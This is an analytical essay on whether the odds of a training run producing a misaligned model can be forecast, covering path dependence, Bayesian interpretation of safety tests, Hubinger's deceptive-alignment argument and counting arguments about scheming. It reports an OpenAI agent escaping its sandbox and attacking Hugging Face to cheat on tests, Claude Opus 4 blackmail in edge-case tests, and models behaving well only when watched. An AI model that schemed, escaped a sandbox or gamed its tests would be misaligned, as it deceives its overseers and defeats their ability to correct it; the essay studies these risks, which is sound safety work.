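### Stable odds for an unstable outcome

The riddled-basin experiments offer some evidence of this kind. In the earlier version of their paper, Ly and Gong also took one set of starting weights for their VGG-12 classifier and looked at the networks that result from flipping the last binary digit of a single weight, which is the smallest change the computer can represent.

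Of these networks, 60.7% ended with the same set of vanished neurons as the reference run, and the rest ended elsewhere. If we pick two of them at random, the probability that exactly one reaches the reference destination is

2 × 0.607 × 0.393 = 0.477

(The probability that the two end in different places may be somewhat higher, because two networks that both miss the reference destination can also differ from each other.)

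This agrees with the near-zero uncertainty exponent that Ly and Gong measured around the same starting point. The share of pairs that disagreed stayed close to 0.477 as the difference in starting weights varied over ten orders of magnitude.

Small random errors spoil a forecast of where an individual run ends up, but they leave the odds about the same, at least around this starting point. Someone who knew the starting weights to only a few digits could train 400 networks from random points in that range and estimate the 60.7% to within about 5 percentage points.

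However, Ly and Gong found the frequency by training the networks, and a stable frequency may still take a lot of computation to predict. The errors of a real shortcut also wouldn't be small and random, because replacing the network with a smaller one, or leaving out part of the data, changes every run systematically and could shift the odds. Finally, the 60.7% applies only to one small neighbourhood, and to vanished neurons rather than to a rule or a goal.

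### Is it like weather and climate?

*Chaos and Climate* (Annan and Connolley, 2005), a post on the climate science blog RealClimate, gives the standard account of how weather and climate forecasts differ. It compares forecasting the weather to predicting where the next bubble will rise in a pot of boiling water, which depends on the exact state of the water now. Forecasting the climate is like predicting the water's average temperature, which depends on outside conditions such as air pressure.

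They illustrate the first point with two runs of an atmospheric model that differed by one part in 10¹⁵ in the air pressure at a single place. Within about two months, their weather was completely different. For the second point, they use a much simpler chaotic model. Changing its starting state gives a different path with the same long-run statistics. Raising a parameter that represents heating from 26 to 28 shifts those statistics, and raising it to 30 shifts them by the same amount again.

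The comparison supports the claim that chaos in single runs doesn't prevent forecasts of the distribution. But scientists get climate forecasts mostly by running simulations and collecting statistics. Weather forecasters do the same when they want probabilities. According to ECMWF's *Introduction to chaos, predictability and ensemble forecasts*, the European weather centre runs its model 51 times, with slightly different starting conditions and slightly different equations, and uses the spread of results to give the odds of rain or storms.

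So climate scientists still need simulations to get their statistics. This works because the simulations are far simpler than the climate itself. A climate model leaves out individual molecules, small gusts and most clouds, and still produces useful statistics. A training run is already a computation, so rerunning it saves no compute. Forecasters would need a simplified version of training that ignores most of the weights but still predicts the probabilities of different outcomes correctly. The seven summary statistics for the two-cluster network provide such a model, but nobody has one for a language model.

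Training is also harder to forecast than climate because one long run can't replace many separate ones. A long climate simulation passes through many kinds of weather, so averaging over time gives the odds of each. A training run usually settles on one outcome. If 90% of runs learn rule A and 10% learn rule B, a run that has learned rule A won't normally spend a tenth of any further training on rule B.

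Training can also respond less smoothly to changes in conditions than Annan and Connolley's simple model, in which equal changes in heating have equal effects. In the Bayesian account of training, about 10% more data could move nearly all the probability from one solution to the other. Near such a threshold, a forecaster needs a very accurate model of training to get even the rough odds right.

### Replies to the claim that theory is impossible

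Some sceptics doubt that any useful theory of deep learning is possible, whether or not they base this on irreducibility. Simon and colleagues reply to several of the sceptics' arguments in their case for learning mechanics.

One argument is that capable people have tried for decades to develop a theory and have not succeeded. Simon and colleagues answer that large, successful networks are recent, that experiments on them now reveal regularities nobody could have seen before, and that the major sciences also took decades to develop. This reply is fair, and the lack of a theory so far is only weak evidence that there can't be one.

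Another argument is that theorists can only analyse systems that are far simpler than a large language model. Simon and colleagues agree that a full account of language models is a long way off, but point out that partial theories are already useful, for example in choosing a large model's hyperparameters from experiments on small models. However, a theory that helps with hyperparameters may not help predict the odds of a particular behaviour.

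They address the objection that what matters is a model's high-level behaviour, which equations about weights can't capture. They reply that deep learning needs study at several levels, and they compare learning mechanics to physics, the study of mechanisms inside trained networks to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. This leaves a gap for anyone who wants to forecast a model's goals, because learning mechanics has the best prospects for exact calculation but is the furthest of the three from goals, and most of the connections between levels have yet to be worked out.

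Others say the real need is a theory of data. Simon and colleagues think both are necessary. A theory of data would matter a great deal for forecasting the distribution, because the odds that a model learns one rule rather than another can depend on details of the training data.

None of these replies directly addresses irreducibility, but two other parts of their case are more relevant. First, they note that different networks often develop similar internal representations, and argue that behaviour shared by many systems should depend mainly on what those systems have in common, which ought to be simpler than any one of them. Second, they expect learning mechanics to break down for small, handcrafted and otherwise special networks. These would include the designed networks in the universality proofs, so those proofs don't count against learning mechanics.

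The argument from shared behaviour is weakest when runs of the same setup split between two rules, because the choice of rule is by definition something the runs don't share. A forecast of the odds would be most useful in these cases, since there is little spread to forecast when nearly all networks end up with the same representation.

### The missing premise

We can infer from the irreducibility of each run that the distribution is irreducible only if we also assume that the odds of the outcome depend on the same fine details that make each run irreducible. Any summary of the setup that takes little compute to produce would then leave out something needed to estimate those odds.

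The premise can be true for Welper's network, because the odds are 0 or 1 depending on the last step of a long computation. It is false when a random bit reverses the answer, and for the XOR network, where the odds follow from counting signs. It also looks false for the loss of a large model, since loss curves follow regular patterns that researchers can extrapolate from smaller models.

Nobody has shown whether the premise is true for rules and goals that the training data leave open. The available evidence from small models points weakly against it. The grammar experiments varied a coarse property of the data, the share of copied sentences with a clause in the middle. At one extreme this share determined the outcome, and at the other it made one outcome much more likely. In the addition experiments, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually with model size. We would have no reason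 to expect such orderly trends if the odds depended on irreducible details.

These were simple tasks with only a few plausible solutions, and the researchers knew in advance what to measure. The goals of a capable agent might depend on many more interacting features of its training. That could make the odds very hard to estimate even if the premise is false, because a summary that is easy to compute can exist without anyone knowing what it should include.

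## Which decisions about alignment need the distribution, and which need the particular run?

Developers have to decide whether to train and release models even though nobody can yet estimate how likely a run is to produce a model with the wrong goals. Decisions about which training setup to use and whether to allow a run to start depend on the distribution, because there is no model to examine yet. The decision to deploy is about one finished model, but the distribution still affects how much a developer should trust a test of that model. Deciding whether to stop a run midway or retrain after a failed test requires forecasts of both the distribution and the particular run.

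### Before a run starts

A developer choosing between two training setups compares their outcome distributions. The setup with fewer misaligned runs isn't always better, because some kinds of misalignment are easier to detect than others. Suppose 5% of runs with setup A are misaligned and a test catches a fifth of them, while 10% of runs with setup B are misaligned and the test catches four-fifths. If the test also wrongly flags 5% of aligned models under either setup, a model that passes has a 4.2% chance of being misaligned under A and a 2.3% chance under B. B is therefore safer, as long as a misaligned model can't do much harm before the test.

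In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposes legislation that would let the government block risky training. Officials deciding before a run starts would have to rely on the plan for the run, results from smaller runs, and experience with similar models, all of which are evidence about the distribution. Knowing the seed wouldn't help in practice, because nobody can turn a seed into a forecast without a lot of computation, and the developer can easily change the seed.

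Blocking a run can also prevent harm that happens before anyone tests the finished model. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to stay in, and attacked the AI repository Hugging Face to cheat on its tests. The relevant figure for this kind of harm is the share of all runs that are dangerous, which is higher than the share among models that pass a test.

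Amodei argues that the right choices can make the risks of building AI very small, and rejects the idea that building it is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Each training run is still a draw from a distribution, but developers can change that distribution. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Nobody could have predicted which model the run would produce, but the delay was worthwhile if it made a good one more likely.

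In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that careless developers can make the risks much worse, but objects that Amodei asserts without argument that good choices will make them small. Their disagreement is about the distribution, and a single good model from Anthropic would do little to resolve it because both of them could have expected one.

### While a run is under way

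A developer deciding whether to stop a run has to compare it with a new run. Suppose that halfway through training, the developer estimates a 60% chance that this run will end up misaligned. If only 10% of new runs with the same setup end up misaligned, starting again is attractive. If 60% do, a new run is no better than this one, and the developer should change the setup.

OpenAI made decisions of both kinds in August 2026, when it paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the pause: the Hugging Face incident, and early evidence from a particular upcoming model, Astra, that it might have reached a critical level of cybersecurity capability.

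OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to study how models behave and to test its safeguards, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The large run hadn't started, so the decision depended on a forecast of the distribution of its possible outcomes, based on the smaller runs.

Monitoring a run also takes computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much as the model activity it monitors. OpenAI aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious behaviour.

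### Testing the finished model

According to Amodei, whether developers lose control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Careful training improves the distribution of possible outcomes. Once training ends, developers can look inside the particular model it produced and decide whether to hold it back.

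Suppose a test catches 80% of misaligned models and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. Let p be the share of runs that are misaligned. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model that passes is misaligned is

P(misaligned | pass) = 0.20p / (0.20p + 0.95(1 − p))

The top line is the share of all runs that are misaligned and pass, and the bottom line is the share that pass. The same test gives very different assurance depending on p:

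| Share of runs misaligned | Chance that a model that passes is misaligned | Chance that a model that fails is misaligned | Average number of runs until one passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3% | 64% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 17% | 94% | 1.7 |
| 99% | 95% | 99.9% | 4.8 |

A pass always divides the odds of misalignment by 0.95/0.20 = 4.75, which helps a lot when the odds start at 1 to 9 but makes little difference when they start at 99 to 1. Some writers argue that nearly all runs go wrong. If 99% of runs are misaligned, lowering the risk to 1% requires a test that misaligned models pass about 9,800 times less often than good ones. If 10% are misaligned, a test they pass 11 times less often is enough.

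So a developer needs at least a very rough estimate of p to interpret a test result. Two developers could run the same test, both get a pass, and reasonably make opposite decisions about deployment because their setups have different track records.

Inspection also takes time. Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later ones. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that this gives researchers more time to study a model before it contributes to the next one. Without that check, a misaligned model could make its successor more likely to be misaligned too, and successive runs would no longer be independent draws.

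### Retraining after a failed test

If a model fails, the developer can retrain with new seeds until one passes. When the runs are independent and p is known, the model that eventually passes carries the same risk as any other model that passes. Retraining therefore helps only when good runs are common. At p = 99%, getting a pass takes fewer than five runs on average, but the model that passes is misaligned 95% of the time.

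In practice nobody knows p, and each failure is evidence that it is high. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that 10% or 99% of runs are misaligned. If the first model passes, it is misaligned with probability 20%. If the first fails and the second passes, the second is misaligned with probability 58%. If the first two fail and the third passes, the third is misaligned with probability 87%, so a developer who reports only the final pass leaves out much of the evidence.

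Runs can also fail in correlated ways. Developers will be tempted to repeat only the last stage of training, because pretraining is expensive. Suppose half of all pretrained checkpoints lead to a misaligned model whatever the later seed, and a test for misalignment has an independent 20% chance of missing the problem each time. A developer who repeats the last stage until a model passes will eventually get a pass from every checkpoint, so the deployed model is misaligned half the time, the same as with no test. If the developer is limited to three attempts, a model that passes has a 33% chance of being misaligned, compared with 17% if every attempt starts again from pretraining.

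The jailbreak experiment by Chang and colleagues gives this worry some support, because models that shared a pretraining run had almost the same pattern of failures. If the same is true of misalignment, a developer would have to go back to an earlier stage of training to have a real chance of a different outcome.

There may also be a kind of misalignment that the test never detects, so every run could have it and still pass. Three hundred passes in a row would normally put the failure rate below about 1%, but here that bound would cover only the failures that the test can detect.

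### One model copied everywhere, or many separate runs

Suppose each training run has a 1% chance of producing a model that fails dangerously in some situation. If the whole world uses copies of one model, there is a 99% chance that none of them has the flaw and a 1% chance that they all do. If 20 developers each train their own model independently, the chance that at least one is flawed is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

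The expected share of flawed models is 1% in both cases, so which arrangement is safer depends on how many flawed models it takes to cause a disaster. If one is enough, a disaster is about 18 times as likely with separate runs as with a single shared model. If good models can contain a few bad ones, so that it takes at least three flawed models out of 20, the chance with separate runs is about 0.1%, a tenth of the risk from a single shared model.

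Models from separate developers are unlikely to fail independently, because the developers use similar data and methods. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that a shared flaw affects all 20 models, and otherwise each model has its own 0.5% chance of being flawed. Each model's total risk is still about 1%. Compared with full independence, the chance of at least one failure falls from about 18% to 10%, but the chance that all 20 fail rises from effectively zero to 0.5%. A small shared risk can therefore account for nearly all the risk that every model fails.

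A developer with one widely copied model can concentrate all testing on it and apply what they learn to every copy, whereas 20 different models would each need their own tests. But copies are poor checks on each other because they share the same blind spots.

### Path dependence between runs and over time

Path dependence is Hebbar and Hubinger's term for how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of its training. How much we can learn about a model from another model, or from an earlier checkpoint of the same model, depends on this sensitivity.

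If path dependence is high, the mechanisms a network learns early shape the rest of training. Those mechanisms differ between runs, so the finished models differ too, but a property present halfway through training will probably last. If path dependence is low, different runs produce similar models, but training may get there by replacing early mechanisms with better ones, so a test halfway through could be misleading.

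Hebbar and Hubinger illustrate this with two possible features, one associated with accepting human correction and the other with deception. In one scenario, whichever feature forms first excludes the other, so checking late in training which one is present reliably predicts the final model. In another, the run seems to have settled on one of them, but a new component then appears late in training and destroys both, along with any safety that depended on the correction feature. They are especially concerned about general reasoning abilities that develop late and replace much of what the model learned earlier.

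This account combines agreement between runs with persistence over time within a run. Treating path dependence as a single scale assumes that the more runs agree, the less their properties persist. Hebbar and Hubinger say they don't know whether this is true. If the two can vary separately, there are four cases, and each calls for different tests:

| | Properties last once they appear | Properties can change late |
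|---|---|---|
| **Runs agree** | Early tests work, and results from one run apply to others | Early tests mislead, but finished models from earlier runs are a good guide |
| **Runs differ** | Each run needs its own test, which can be done early | Only a test of the finished model is reliable |

Some results from small experiments already don't fit on a single scale. Nearly all wide networks trained on modular addition learn the same set of frequencies, but their accuracy on new sums can jump late in training. Some of the small grammar models differed between seeds and also kept switching between rules.

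A simple formula shows how much persistence matters to someone testing a model midway. Let q be the chance that a late change wipes out whatever the test measured and leaves the run with the same odds as a new one. Then

chance of misalignment at the end = (1 − q) × (chance after the test) + q × (chance for a new run)

In a setup where 10% of runs are misaligned, a run that fails the test described above midway through training has a 64% chance of ending up misaligned if nothing changes late (q = 0), and a run that passes has a 2.3% chance. At q = 1/2, these chances become 37% and 6%. At q = 1, both are 10%, so the test doesn't help predict the outcome and isn't worth paying for.

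Agreement between runs matters more for consistency between developers. If small differences in training have little effect, one company's safety results should apply to another company that uses a similar method. If they have large effects, companies may have to copy each other's procedures exactly. Hebbar and Hubinger point out that if the details that matter for alignment also matter for capabilities, a developer who copies a procedure badly will notice the mistake because the model will be worse. But they think it more likely that alignment is more sensitive to these details than capabilities are.

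Agreement isn't always good news either. If every run reaches the same bad result, early interventions may do nothing to prevent it.

Several commenters on the post disagreed about how path-dependent training is. One was willing to bet that most current architectures have almost no path dependence, since results replicate so well. Another replied that in a tiny network trained on toy data, penalizing large weights for only the first 100 steps changed how the network divided up the data, and the change was still there 5,000 steps later. A third noted that induction heads, parts of a transformer that continue patterns from earlier in a text, form at about the same point in training across a range of model sizes.

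The most important objection was that there may be no general answer, because some training processes are probably highly path-dependent and others aren't. The commenter who raised it said developers should ask how path-dependent each process is and perhaps choose a process on that basis, and Hubinger agreed. The commenter added that low path dependence is much harder to prove than high, because it requires showing that two models are equivalent on practically every input. In the grammar experiments, agreement between seeds depended on the training data, which supports treating each process separately.

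*Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, an Alignment Forum post, argues that fine-tuning the largest language models is probably path-dependent because developers stop pretraining while further training would still improve the model. The evidence comes from smaller models. Separately fine-tuned copies of BERT often end up in different valleys of the loss landscape and generalize differently, while copies of RoBERTa, a similar model with much longer pretraining, tend to end up in the same valley.

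If so, developers couldn't tell from the training process alone how a fine-tuned model will generalize and might need to look inside it. They could also fine-tune several versions and keep the ones that pass their tests, but this only works if the versions really differ. Longer pretraining might make the versions more alike, but they could all be bad. The post is openly speculative, and later experiments by Kwok and colleagues count against a simple rule that more pretraining gives more consistent results, because the BERT checkpoint with the most pretraining was sometimes the most sensitive.

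### The case for understanding training in advance

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that safe AI requires understanding how training data shapes a model's internal structure, and how that structure determines its behaviour in new situations. They object to relying on tests mainly because two models can behave identically on every available test and differently after deployment. In the example above, the test caught 80% of misaligned models. But a model might behave well only because it is being tested, and researchers who have never identified such a model can't measure how often they miss one.

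They also point out that the usual alignment methods mostly work by changing the training data. Developers fine-tune models on examples of good behaviour, or train them on human judgements about which answers are better. If developers influence a model's values this way, they need to know which data produces which values. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, a 2025 talk, adds that networks with the same architecture become completely different models when trained on different data, while different architectures trained on the same data often learn similar representations.

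Even excellent data may not be enough to align a model. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that a model can learn a simple shortcut that follows a long list of rules in most cases without adopting the values behind them. Compressing a finished model to run on a phone could make this worse, since compression tends to sacrifice accuracy for simplicity. There is also evidence that people can easily undo current safety training, which suggests that the training changes models only shallowly.

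The paper and the talk compare AI to early steam engines, which engineers improved by trial and error until higher pressures caused fatal accidents. After a boiler explosion killed ten people in Norwich in 1817, a parliamentary committee recommended stronger iron, safety valves and pressure tests. Thermodynamics came later and explained how engines behave at pressures and temperatures nobody had tried. The comparison supports developing theory in the long run, but also inspection, because the committee's measures were available decades before the theory.

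### The case for inspecting the finished model

The opposite view is that a developer deploys one model and should study that model. The developer has all of its weights and can copy it, put the copies in thousands of situations and reset them each time, which nobody can do with a human employee. If the test is good enough, the distribution hardly matters. When misaligned models never pass the test, every model that passes is aligned, even if 99% of runs produce misaligned models.

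This approach also avoids depending on a theory of training that may never be developed. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge the objections that practical methods have worked so far without much theory and may continue to, and that understanding how data shapes models may be too difficult, so effort should go into safeguards and policy. They accept that the understanding needed for safety may be unattainable. They answer the more extreme claim that networks can't be understood at all by citing tools that have found interpretable structure inside large language models, but those tools also strengthen the case for inspection.

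The main weakness of relying on inspection alone is that it's hard to know how good a test is. To show that a test misses fewer than one in 10,000 misaligned models, researchers would need to run it on about 30,000 misaligned models and catch every one. They could create some deliberately, but these might be easier to catch than models that became misaligned by accident. A developer who can't show that the test is this reliable also needs a reason to think that misaligned runs are uncommon.

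Relying on the distribution alone has a similar weakness. Until theory can predict how often training produces a misaligned model, developers can only estimate the rate by inspecting finished models, and a test that misses some kinds of misalignment will make the estimate too low. Even with a correct estimate of 1%, a developer still wouldn't know whether a particular model is misaligned.

This is probably why few people hold either view in its pure form. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues themselves want both better tools for reading a model's internal structure and better ways to choose its training data. If a model passes a test, halving the prior odds that a run is misaligned halves the final odds, and so does halving the test's miss rate. Where a developer should spend the next month of work therefore depends partly on which is easier to halve, but a better test can't prevent harm that happens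 before anyone runs it.

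## Do arguments for misalignment concern all runs, most runs or a few?

How informative a test result is depends on the share of runs that are misaligned, which nobody has measured for highly capable models. The best-known arguments for misalignment rarely mention random seeds, but some imply that nearly every run ends up misaligned, and others only that most do. Some critics think misaligned runs are rare or don't happen at all.

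### Different goals, same bad result

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They don't claim to know what goals such an AI would have. In a passage Quirk quotes in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, they distinguish hard calls from easy calls. It is easy to predict that your lottery ticket will lose, though nobody can say which numbers will come up, and that an ice cube in hot water will melt, though nobody can say where each molecule will end up. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book's easy call is that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it.

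In the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why the goals are hard to predict. *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than...* gives the example of an AI trained to paint your barn red, which may come to like smooth arm movements, bright colours or your approval. Each of these drives produces a red barn during training. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* they compare such drives to a squirrel's urge to hoard nuts. Squirrels evolved this instinct rather than a plan to survive the winter and reproduce, because the instinct was easier for evolution to reach and worked well enough. They expect gradient descent to take similar shortcuts, and the resulting drives to lead to strange outcomes once an AI is much smarter and has more options.

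Let P(g) be the chance that training produces goal g, and d(g) the chance that a superintelligence with that goal causes a disaster. Then

P(disaster) = Σ_g P(g) d(g)

If d(g) is close to 1 for every goal that training is at all likely to produce, the sum is close to 1 whatever the individual P(g) are. Goals would still vary widely between runs, so forecasting the exact goal of a single run would be nearly impossible. But the forecast would also be nearly useless, because nearly all runs would share the property people care about most.

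The lottery and ice cube analogies give weaker support than they seem to. We can predict that a lottery ticket will lose because we know how the draw works and how few tickets win. In an unfamiliar lottery, if you didn't know how many tickets win, you couldn't confidently predict that yours would lose. For AI, the claim that safe goals have very little total probability has to come from the argument about proxies. The chess comparison in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* supports a different step. As with AlphaZero, we can predict that the chess program Stockfish will win only because we already know that it is trying to win.

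The book suggests that an AI's preferences might be chaotic enough for two attempts at the same training to give different results. Differences between seeds would fit that suggestion, but the argument for misalignment doesn't require them, since every run could end up with the same bad goal. The best evidence against the argument would be models trained from many seeds that all pursue the intended goal in situations very unlike their training.

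Today's models can supply some of this evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* that an AI with strange drives would also be helpful in typical situations. They therefore look at edge cases, such as blackmail by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4. Testing models trained with many different seeds on the same edge cases would show whether the bad behaviour comes from the training setup or appears only in some runs. These tests couldn't show what happens when a model becomes far more capable, which is when Yudkowsky and Soares expect the worst failures.

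*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could disprove. This is a little too strong, because good behaviour in unfamiliar situations, across seeds and at increasing levels of capability, would count against their view. But they don't say how capable a model has to be before its drives diverge from its training objective, so it is hard to say how much good behaviour would be enough to disprove their view.

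### Deceptive alignment by two routes

Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* is about a more specific failure. A *deceptively aligned* model has a goal of its own and behaves well in training so that training won't change that goal before the model can act on it. Other writers call this *scheming*.

Hubinger assumes training so varied and demanding that a model must fully understand what its developers want to do well. Three kinds of model could then perform perfectly. An *internally aligned* model has the developers' goal built in. A *corrigibly aligned* model has the goal of doing whatever the developers want, and learns what that is. A *deceptively aligned* model also learns what they want, but only to get through training. Developers can't distinguish the three by their behaviour during training, so Hubinger asks which kind gradient descent is most likely to produce, first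 assuming high path dependence and then low.

When path dependence is high, the kind of model that training produces depends on how easily training can reach it through small improvements. Early in training, a model learns rough proxies for the intended goal. In one well-known experiment, the coin in a video game was always at the right-hand edge of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead of going for the coin. To become internally aligned, a model would have to perfect its proxies before it learned much about its own training. Hubinger thinks this order is unlikely, because each further improvement to the proxies helps less, and most early gains come from learning about the world.

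At some point, the model's knowledge of what the developers want becomes more accurate than its proxies. Training can then replace the proxies with a pointer to that knowledge, which makes the model corrigibly aligned. But the pointer has to be exactly right. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees will usually follow its mother, but it will follow a person if it sees one first. Each mistake of this kind lowers performance, and correcting them all takes many training steps.

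Making the existing proxies long-term is a much smaller change. A model that wants gold coins for the rest of time, and understands its training, can work out that it should do what the developers want for now. It then immediately performs as well as its understanding allows. The content of its goal no longer affects its performance, so gradient descent puts almost no pressure on the goal to change.

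This reasoning suggests that most runs, but not all, become deceptive. Some could perfect their proxies early or find the right pointer. The deceptive runs would also keep different goals, depending on which proxies they happened to have when they became deceptive. Hubinger doesn't estimate the share of deceptive runs, and says that a proper estimate would add up the probabilities of every path to each kind of model, whereas the talk compares one plausible path for each.

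With low path dependence, all runs reach the same kind of solution, and simplicity and speed determine which kind. Hubinger pictures a model as having knowledge of the world, a procedure for planning, and an objective. Internally aligned, corrigibly aligned and deceptively aligned models have about the same knowledge and planning procedure, so the difference in simplicity comes from the objective. An internally aligned model has to store everything the developers want, and a corrigibly aligned one has to store an accurate pointer to it. A deceptively aligned model needs only some long-term goal, and the simplest one will do. Making the developers' objective more complicated therefore makes the first two kinds of model more complicated, but not the deceptive one.

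Deceptive models are slower, because they have to work out each time that going along with training serves their goal. Hubinger doubts that this will prevent deception, since developers build larger models so that they can do more computation. In one translation experiment, the smallest models that could fit the training data exactly did worst on new data, which suggests that forcing models to be as small as possible makes them generalize badly.

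Suppose that training picks solutions roughly as a Bayesian sampler would, and that each extra bit needed to specify a solution halves its probability. If the simplest aligned solution needs b more bits than the simplest deceptive one, then

P(aligned) = 1/(1 + 2^b)

If the aligned solution is one bit more complex than the misaligned one, a third of runs are aligned. The share falls to a ninth at three bits and about one in a thousand at ten. If the aligned solution is simpler, most runs are aligned. Low path dependence therefore implies that nearly all runs go wrong or nearly none do, unless the two solutions are within a few bits of each other in complexity.

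Hubinger describes alignment as some number of bits "underwater" and doesn't know how many. At 10 bits, about one training run in a thousand would produce an aligned model, so a developer with a perfect test could find one by retraining repeatedly, and a modest change to training might fix the problem. At 10,000 bits, retraining would be hopeless and developers would have to change how training works.

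Both versions assume that models work in a tidy way, but Hubinger calls the talk a simplified story and expects real models to be a mess. Hubinger also makes an exception for models trained only to predict text, guessing that they won't become deceptive because their objective is so simple. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, Yudkowsky and Soares also note that all good predictors give similar outputs.

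If path dependence is high, different seeds should produce different results, and delaying when models are taught about their own training should make fewer of them deceptive. If path dependence is low, all seeds should produce the same result, and that result should switch from aligned to deceptive as the training objective gets more complicated. Repeated runs that stayed aligned under complicated objectives would count against both cases.

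Detecting the deceptive runs is the hard part. Hubinger suggests *honeypots*, fake situations in which a model seems able to misbehave without getting caught. These should catch some early deceptive models, but smarter ones may recognize the trap, so good behavior in a honeypot is weaker evidence than misbehavior. Small models that researchers can train hundreds of times probably don't understand their own training well enough to scheme. For a more capable model, researchers could probably afford to repeat only the later stages of training.

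### Counting goals and weighing them

A simpler argument leaves out the details of training. According to *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), its general form is that if we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys, and have no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith applies this to goals. A schemer can do well in training with almost any long-term goal, while a model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific one. There are therefore "more" schemers, so other things equal we should expect training to produce one. Carlsmith prefers a "hazy" version, whose conclusion is only that scheming deserves substantial weight, because there seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up scheming.

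Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalize. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to fill in the remaining answers has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of those ways give wrong answers to most new problems, but real networks learn to add.

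Training can also reach the bad solutions. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained networks to fit the training data and fail on everything else. These networks were close, in weight space, to one that ordinary training found. They scored below 53% on new data, where guessing would score 50%, while the ordinary network scored 98.5%.

Belrose and Pope argue that it is a mistake to give every possibility the same probability without a reason, because the answer then depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Listing the options as "it happens" and "it doesn't" would make any event 50% likely.

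Let N_S be the number of scheming goals and N_A the number of others, and let w_S and w_A be the average probability that training gives to a goal of each kind. The odds of a schemer are

P(schemer) / P(non-schemer) = (N_S / N_A) × (w_S / w_A)

Counting arguments estimate only how many scheming goals there are for every non-scheming one. The share of runs that produce schemers also depends on how likely training is to produce each goal. If there are a million scheming goals for every other goal and training is equally likely to produce any of them, practically every run produces a schemer. If training is instead 100 million times as likely to produce each non-scheming goal as each scheming one, about 1% of runs do. This relative likelihood is what people dispute, and anyone who knew it could already forecast the distribution over runs.

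The main reply to Belrose and Pope is that a counting argument works if it counts settings of the weights instead of goals. If a model stores its goal in 100 bits, a goal that fixes 10 of them leaves 90 free, so 2⁹⁰ settings produce it. A goal that fixes 40 leaves 60 free, so about a billion times fewer settings produce it. Simpler goals therefore have more settings, and one commenter on the essay argued that this makes counting arguments and simplicity arguments two versions of the same thing. Counting settings explains why networks learn to add, since the rule for addition is short, but it may still favour schemers if a simple long-term goal takes fewer bits to specify than the goal the developers intended.

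Another commenter asked what counting adds once the argument relies on simplicity. If a coin lands heads in 600 of 1,000 flips, most possible guesses about its bias are wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. Training data can narrow down goals in the same way. In the coin game, moving the coin in a couple of percent of training levels was enough to make agents go for the coin, even though many stranger goals also fit the training data.

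Moving the coin works because an agent that has only learned to go right will sometimes miss it, and training then corrects the agent. The strongest objection is that a capable schemer would collect the coin wherever it was, so more examples of this kind wouldn't rule out its goal. The coin agents were far too simple to scheme, so their good behaviour is weak evidence about models that could.

Belrose and Pope also reject the simplicity argument. They argue that memorizing the training answers and outputting a constant everywhere else looks simpler than generalizing, yet networks generalize. This parody is less convincing than the parody of the counting argument, because storing hundreds of separate answers isn't simple. A schemer doesn't need to store answers, since it works out the right ones as it goes.

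Their evidence about real networks is more relevant. They argue that networks behave like collections of shallower networks, which would make long chains of scheming thoughts hard to learn. They also argue that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically on a subtle sign that it is safe to do so. Finally, they doubt that networks have a separate slot for a goal and think "goal" is mostly a description of behaviour, in which case counting possible goals means counting the wrong things.

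The experiments with small models support Belrose and Pope's argument against equal weighting. When the copied sentences were varied enough, the grammar models reliably learned the English rule, although countless other rules fitted the same training questions. But the maze agents often learned something unintended when more than one behaviour fitted their training, so training doesn't always favour what the developers intended.

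To test weighted counting more fairly, researchers could use training data that fit both a simple unintended goal and an intended goal of adjustable complexity, then train a few hundred seeds at each level of complexity. It would support the simplicity argument if the unintended goal became more common as the intended one grew more complex, and count against it if the unintended goal's share stayed flat. Researchers could run this test on small models now, but those models would not be reasoning about training in order to deceive anyone, so the results would show only which of the two goals training tends to produce.

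### If only rare runs go wrong

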